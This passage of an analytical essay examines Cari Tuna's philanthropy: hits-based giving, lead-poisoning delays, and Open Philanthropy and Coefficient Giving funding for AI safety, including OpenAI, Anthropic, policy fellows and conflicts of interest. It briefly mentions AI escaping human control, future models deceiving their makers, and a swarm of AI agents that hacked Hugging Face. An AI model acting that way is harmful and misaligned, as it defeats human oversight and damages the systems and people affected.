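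The longer essay behind that post, on Coefficient Giving's website, proposes putting significant resources behind every worldview the organisation finds highly plausible. A worldview here means a combination of values, beliefs and methods that favours certain causes. Backing only one would also bring "rapidly diminishing returns" as its best opportunities ran out.

This is a better reason for combining safe and risky grants than the usual comparison with investing. A press profile excerpted on Good Ventures' *In the News* page likens malaria prevention to "bonds" and Baker's protein design to "moonshots". Investors hold bonds to limit their losses, but a donor who accepts Karnofsky's arithmetic doesn't need to limit losses, because saving 500 lives for certain counts the same as a 10 percent chance of saving 5,000. Malaria grants are worth including because they do very well on one plausible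 view of what matters and what counts as good evidence.

Open Philanthropy's planned giving shifted towards riskier work. In 2017 about 37 percent of its giving, or $90 million, followed GiveWell's recommendations. In January 2018 Karnofsky expected that share to fall to about 10 percent, with the dollar amount staying roughly constant. He thought more than half of all the money might go to improving civilisation's long-term prospects, including work on AI, but added that the directors, including Tuna, still wanted a significant share for "straightforward charity". The plan for the dollar amount later changed, and in November 2021 Berger explained on the Good Ventures blog why more money would go to GiveWell's top charities.

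Tuna sounded least enthusiastic about risk in her 2026 interview with Stanford PACS. She said that she and her colleagues had no "inherent bias towards high-risk giving" and supported work across the whole range of risk, from malaria medicine to basic science, though she thought avoiding risk entirely would be a mistake.

### Telling a bad bet from bad luck

A short run of failures is weak evidence that a donor who expects most grants to fail has misjudged the odds. In the invented example, if grants succeed or fail independently and each has a 1 in 10 chance of success, ten in a row will fail about 35 percent of the time. If the donor has misjudged badly and the chance is only 1 in 50, the figure is about 82 percent. Fifty failures in a row would be much stronger evidence, since the figures are then 0.5 percent and 36 percent. A long record can therefore test hits-based giving, but only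 if people agree on what counts as a hit and are willing to wait for it.

Some supporters of hits-based giving wanted that test. In December 2016, Wildeford proposed a study to count the approach's successes and offered $1,500 to get it done (*How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, 2016).

Nobody can make a foundation listen to the answer, either. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article counted foundations among the least accountable powerful institutions in the United States, and noted that Open Philanthropy did not disclose its running costs. Open Philanthropy's preference for neglected causes adds to the problem. The farm animal movement spent no more than $25 million a year when Open Philanthropy arrived, and by 2018 Open Philanthropy had put $47 million into it. Groups that depend so heavily on one donor have good reason not to criticise it. Jon Behar, who had served on GiveWell's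 board, saw "a lot of red flags" in the effective altruism movement, whose leaders he considered disproportionately young and lacking in other perspectives. Tuna told Gunther that she considered herself an effective altruist, though she had stressed to O'Neil that she and her colleagues did not agree with everyone in the movement.

Outside criticism sometimes had an effect. Open Philanthropy had funded campaigns to get hens out of cages, and the activist group Direct Action Everywhere argued that this might not improve the birds' lives. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, spent about six weeks reviewing the evidence in 2017. She concluded that the grants had probably done more good than harm, but that the organisation should have checked the research more thoroughly before making them. The admission was unusually frank, although Open Philanthropy was still judging its own work.

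In 2026 Tuna presented philanthropy's lack of outside control as an advantage. She told Stanford PACS that philanthropy is freer to act under uncertainty than governments, which have to satisfy voters, or businesses, which have to satisfy shareholders. She admitted that this meant "constantly making decisions you can't fully defend yet", and that it is not always easy to tell a productive bet from speculation in advance. To separate a bet from "a pure leap of faith", she looks for a credible account of how the work could succeed, people with the right expertise, and a chance of incremental progress even if the final goal is distant.

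Incremental progress is the most useful of these answers to the objection, because a project can miss an early milestone long before anyone knows whether it will be a hit. A 2022 post on the Good Ventures blog describes how Open Philanthropy's staff often recorded predictions when investigating a grant, such as a 70 percent chance that the grantee would reach its first milestone within a year. Comparing these forecasts with the results can reveal overconfidence fairly quickly, but outsiders can do this only if the organisation publishes both.

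Tuna also said that some science grants had "stalled or failed to produce meaningful results", but she didn't name any. The success she named was Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. The prize is good evidence that her staff picked an exceptional scientist, but weaker evidence of what their money added, since Baker had already worked on protein design for about 25 years by the time of the 2018 article.

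Tuna was more specific about lead poisoning. Open Philanthropy identified it as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it decided to wait for more data and research. Lead does irreversible damage to children's brains and bodies, and Tuna said "those are years we can't get back". A programme officer's biography on the Skoll Foundation's website attributes more than a million deaths a year to lead exposure. Open Philanthropy and other donors have since created the Lead Exposure Action Fund. Fortune put the fund at $100 million, according to an excerpt on Good Ventures' *In the News* page. A count of hits and misses would not have revealed this mistake, because there was no grant to count. Tuna had worried in 2014 about making this kind of error by being too cautious, but she did not say whether the caution over lead was hers or her staff's.

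## AI risk: what was funded and what Tuna said, 2012 to 2024

Tuna and Moskovitz invested in AI development three years before they first funded work to make AI safer. On 21 August 2012 the start-up Vicarious announced a $15 million investment round led by Good Ventures LLC, a for-profit firm founded by Moskovitz that pledged all its earnings to the couple's foundation. Vicarious was trying to build software that could think and learn like a person, and had started with a system for interpreting photographs and videos.

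Vicarious (2012) quoted Moskovitz and Tuna in its press release. Moskovitz, who was joining the board, said the technology could "improve all lives and revolutionize every industry". Tuna said, "It's essential that the right people bring this technology into the world," and that the company's two founders shared her mission to help humanity thrive.

The compliment in the press release is weak evidence of what Tuna believed, but she seems to have thought already that it mattered who built advanced AI. She did not say what might happen if the wrong people built it. Vicarious (2020) later reported a $50 million round led by Khosla Ventures, and Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Alphabet, has since bought Vicarious.

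### From a speculative candidate to a priority

By December 2014 AI was on the couple's list of possible dangers. Cha included it among those that seemed "inspired by old-time science fiction novels", and described the risk by asking whose responsibility it was to think about computers becoming self-aware. Cha's wording misses the usual worry that a very capable system might pursue goals nobody intended, whether or not it is conscious. Tuna's remark about anything that could "seriously derail humanity's progress" referred to the whole list, which she called "pretty scary".

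Open Philanthropy made its first grant for AI safety in 2015. It gave just over $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, for a research competition that Elon Musk had already backed with $10 million. Few people took the threat from AI seriously then, according to Time's 2024 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, which includes Tuna.

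In May 2016, Karnofsky argued on Open Philanthropy's blog for doing much more about AI risk. He defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10 percent or more. Very few funders were working on the risks. Berger, by then chief executive, made much the same argument in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), and recalled thinking of AI as "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

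The 10 percent figure is the chance of transformative AI, not of disaster, so the case for grants also depends on how likely the technology is to go badly wrong and on whether researchers can do anything useful before it exists. Whether early research could help was the hardest question to judge in 2016, because nobody could test a safety method on the kind of system it was meant for.

Karnofsky came to this view over several years. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he listed AI risk first among three subjects on which his opinion had changed "fairly dramatically." He was especially concerned with value alignment, the problem of giving an AI system goals that match what people want.

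In August 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI, with Open Philanthropy as its main funder. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI August, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) reported the launch and included a photograph of Tuna with MacAskill at EA Global. In 2019 Open Philanthropy supported the programme that became ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, which trains researchers for 10 to 12 weeks. According to an article by the funder's staff in Stanford Social Innovation Review, hundreds of people have since taken part, and over 80 percent of them went on to work in AI safety and security. That figure presumably includes some people who would have done this work without the programme.

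### OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest early grant, made in 2017, was $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory. Open Philanthropy explained on its grant page that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, and less from the extra money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy also disclosed on the page that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario was a researcher at OpenAI and an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

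Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). The effect of his seat is hard to establish because nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved without him. A general grant to an AI developer can make its systems more capable as well as safer. Open Philanthropy was therefore betting that the benefit of influencing a leading developer would outweigh the harm of helping it advance, and that bet looks worse if the influence ended when Karnofsky left.

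In 2021 the couple invested in Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei had founded with other former OpenAI staff. Anthropic later hired Karnofsky. The reasoning in Tuna's remark about Vicarious would also fit OpenAI and Anthropic, since all three companies presented themselves as responsible builders of powerful AI, but she has not explained the OpenAI grant or the Anthropic investment that way.

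### How much of the giving went to AI

By September 2024, Open Philanthropy had given away about $3 billion, including roughly $400 million for AI, according to Time. Although this was only about 13 percent of its giving, it made Open Philanthropy one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI safety because the field was so small.

Giving to AI was also rising fast by then. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work puts 2024's commitments to technical safety, security and training people for the field at $168 million. If those commitments were spread evenly over the year, about $110 million came before Time's listing. The other $290 million or so would then cover 2015 to 2023, averaging about $32 million a year. This estimate is rough because the two sources may count AI grants differently, but commitments in 2024 were probably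 about five times the earlier annual average.

The increases since then have been much larger. Commitments reached $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

AI's share has grown too. In September 2026 Smith reported that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion that year, which would make AI about half of the total. But Reid reported that the organisation has also committed $1 billion this year to GiveWell's recommendations, and it has committed at least $150 million to biosecurity, so the total will probably be higher than $2 billion and AI's share somewhat below half. The largest single grant was still for bednets, $212 million in August 2026 towards nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The largest AI safety grant was $160 million, to a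 new research organisation called Resolution.

### What Tuna said about AI

Tuna said very little about this at the time. By the end of 2024, nearly all her known comments in print specifically about AI were her remark about Vicarious and a short statement she emailed to Time twelve years later.

In her statement to Time, Tuna responded to the criticism that Open Philanthropy concentrated on extreme dangers, such as AI helping terrorists or escaping human control, and neglected harms that were already happening, such as biased decisions. "Today's AI biases foreshadow tomorrow's critical risks," she wrote. She said she was proud to support research into how AI systems work and how to make them reliable and safe.

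This reply has some merit, because biased and dangerous models can both result from training that teaches a system something its makers did not intend, and research that reveals what a model has learned could help with both. But it leaves open which problem should get priority. A group trying to stop an unfair hiring system needs audits and legal protections now, and a grant for studying how future models might deceive their makers may never help that group. Tuna did not say how she would divide money between the two problems.

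Tuna was much more forthcoming in her 2026 interview with Stanford PACS, when asked what she had changed her mind about. She said she had cared most about global health, where she spent her days and the work felt tangible. She was "always glad" that colleagues were working on AI safety, but she "didn't fully feel the urgency the way they did". She said that when the funding began in 2015, the field was small, most people found the risks speculative, and any effects seemed far away.

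Tuna said that AI then kept improving, faster each year, and "the urgency became very real to me, too". She credited the accumulating evidence of progress and her trust in the colleagues closest to it, rather than any single argument. She felt no less urgency about global health, particularly as large institutions had pulled back from it. She said she had changed her mind most about how important it is for the people with the deepest understanding to set an organisation's direction, even towards work that felt less intuitive to her.

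The earlier record mostly supports this account. Tuna and Time both give 2015 as the starting date. She said almost nothing about AI, which is consistent with her approving the work without feeling strongly about it, and Karnofsky made the detailed public arguments. Berger similarly joined to research global health and was a bit sceptical of the AI work at first, according to Smith.

Vicarious is harder to reconcile with Tuna's 2026 account, in which she does not mention the company. In 2012 she called it "essential" that the right people develop AI, so she cannot have thought the subject trivial. Most likely, she and Moskovitz were excited about AI well before she was worried about it. She gives no date for her change of mind.

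Tuna also describes her role more modestly than the press does. By her own account, her main contribution was to trust people who were more worried than she was. The press accounts are right about the money. Forbes credited her with having "steered millions into AI safety research" years before ChatGPT, and Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, also wrote that she was funding such work long before ChatGPT.

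Tuna was persuaded partly by faster progress in AI, which is public evidence that the technology could arrive soon but does not show that safety grants work. On whether the grants work, she relied more on the judgement of her colleagues, many of whom came from the same small community as the people they funded. Berger told Smith that the early bets "look quite prescient", which is fair as a comment on the choice of cause but does not establish whether the grants have reduced the danger.

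Tuna now describes three kinds of AI work. The first is finding out what the most advanced systems can do, through tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking or biological research, and journalism that informs the public. The second is protecting against the worst outcomes. This includes technical research, such as work on detecting when a system is pursuing the wrong goals, and policy proposals from think tanks. The third is training people for jobs in AI safety and governance in government, universities and civil society.

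Tuna argues that philanthropy should be involved because companies have strong commercial incentives to make AI more capable and no comparable incentive to make it safe. She also expects great benefits from AI, citing Baker's protein design. With Vicarious, her hopes rested on the founders' character, but she now wants people outside AI companies to be able to check them.

### One donor in a small field

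Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* calls Coefficient Giving "the current biggest player" among the organisations that could receive and distribute the employees' donations. People in the effective altruism movement have worried for years about relying on one couple. In September 2020, someone asked on the EA Forum how dependent the movement was on Moskovitz and Tuna. When a single funder dominates a field, researchers have a reason to choose projects it will like, and its errors of judgement can affect the whole field.

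In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of smaller fields, including the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates and the possible moral status of digital minds. Together these fields had received less than 5 percent of its annual grants. The main AI safety programme continued, but Good Ventures did not plan to enter new fields in the near term. Berger shared the news on the EA Forum, where Moskovitz answered questions. He explained that money was not the only limit, since unusual or controversial grants also took up his and Tuna's time and attention and could damage their reputation.

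Open Philanthropy could still look for other donors to fund the work Good Ventures was leaving. But a cut that is small for a foundation can remove most of the money from a neglected field. The decision also complicates Tuna's account of letting experts set the direction, because the donors stopped funding fields in which Open Philanthropy's specialists had recommended grants. Her trust in specialists allowed AI safety to grow for years before she felt its urgency, but the couple kept the power to reject the specialists' recommendations.

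Coefficient Giving's main response to the worry about dependence is to bring in other donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS that these donors provided more than $200 million in 2025. This reduces the field's dependence on the couple's fortune, but it does less to reduce dependence on Coefficient Giving's judgement if the same staff choose the grants. Those staff now decide quickly. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides its investigator, and the organisation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

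Berger makes a stronger case for the funding. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that Coefficient Giving helped to start, was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Berger told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". That is a good reason to be glad of the money, but it also means that Redwood would be in trouble if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it.

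### Influence on policy

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and steer them towards licensing rules that could protect the leading AI companies from competition. Open Philanthropy's connections to OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened the second fear. Other critics, especially in the industry, think that safety fears are exaggerated.

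Berger told Smith that official AI safety institutes had struggled to keep their staff, and that philanthropy could build technical expertise before governments were ready to regulate. Regulators might later hire the people it had trained. Training them is a sensible use of charitable money if they give independent advice. Critics worry about it because a funder that trains many of a government's experts can shape policy without lobbying for a particular law.

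Donors of all kinds pay for policy research, and AI companies have far more money to spend on lobbying than safety groups do, which makes Open Philanthropy's role less unusual. But voters still have no say in which experts it supports. It would help to disclose clearly who pays the fellows and to fund people who disagree about which risks matter most.

### Financial stakes in AI companies

The couple's investment in Anthropic creates a more direct conflict of interest. They are major funders of groups that examine AI companies and propose rules for them, while money they control grows if Anthropic does well. Coacci reported that they had moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest its returns. This largely removes the concern about personal enrichment, but the conflict remains because a rise in Anthropic's value would still mean more money for the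 causes they care about.

Coefficient Giving's future donors may have the same problem, because much of the new money it hopes to attract would come from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web argued in September 2026 that independent scrutiny of AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", and that a fall in those valuations would shrink the budget for checking AI just as the case for checking it grew stronger. The claim that scrutiny depends on valuations is convincing, but the predicted effect of a fall is less certain, because a crash could also slow AI development, and donations already made would not disappear. Berger responded to the broader suspicion by saying that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less of a personal stake in the rivalry between the two companies.

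Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies working on AI or biosecurity when it thinks their work will do good. In October 2026 it announced that from then on it would immediately donate any equity from such investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, the charity that received Tuna's first publicly announced grant in 2011. Coefficient Giving said it was doing this to keep its work on AI policy "credibly independent", according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The charity does not expect cash from the gift for some time and calls its value uncertain.

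As worded, the pledge covers equity from future investments of this kind, not the Anthropic stake the couple acquired in 2021. That stake is probably worth far more than anything the pledge will produce soon. If owning shares in a small AI safety company could make Coefficient Giving's policy work look less independent, a $500 million holding in a leading AI developer is a more serious concern.
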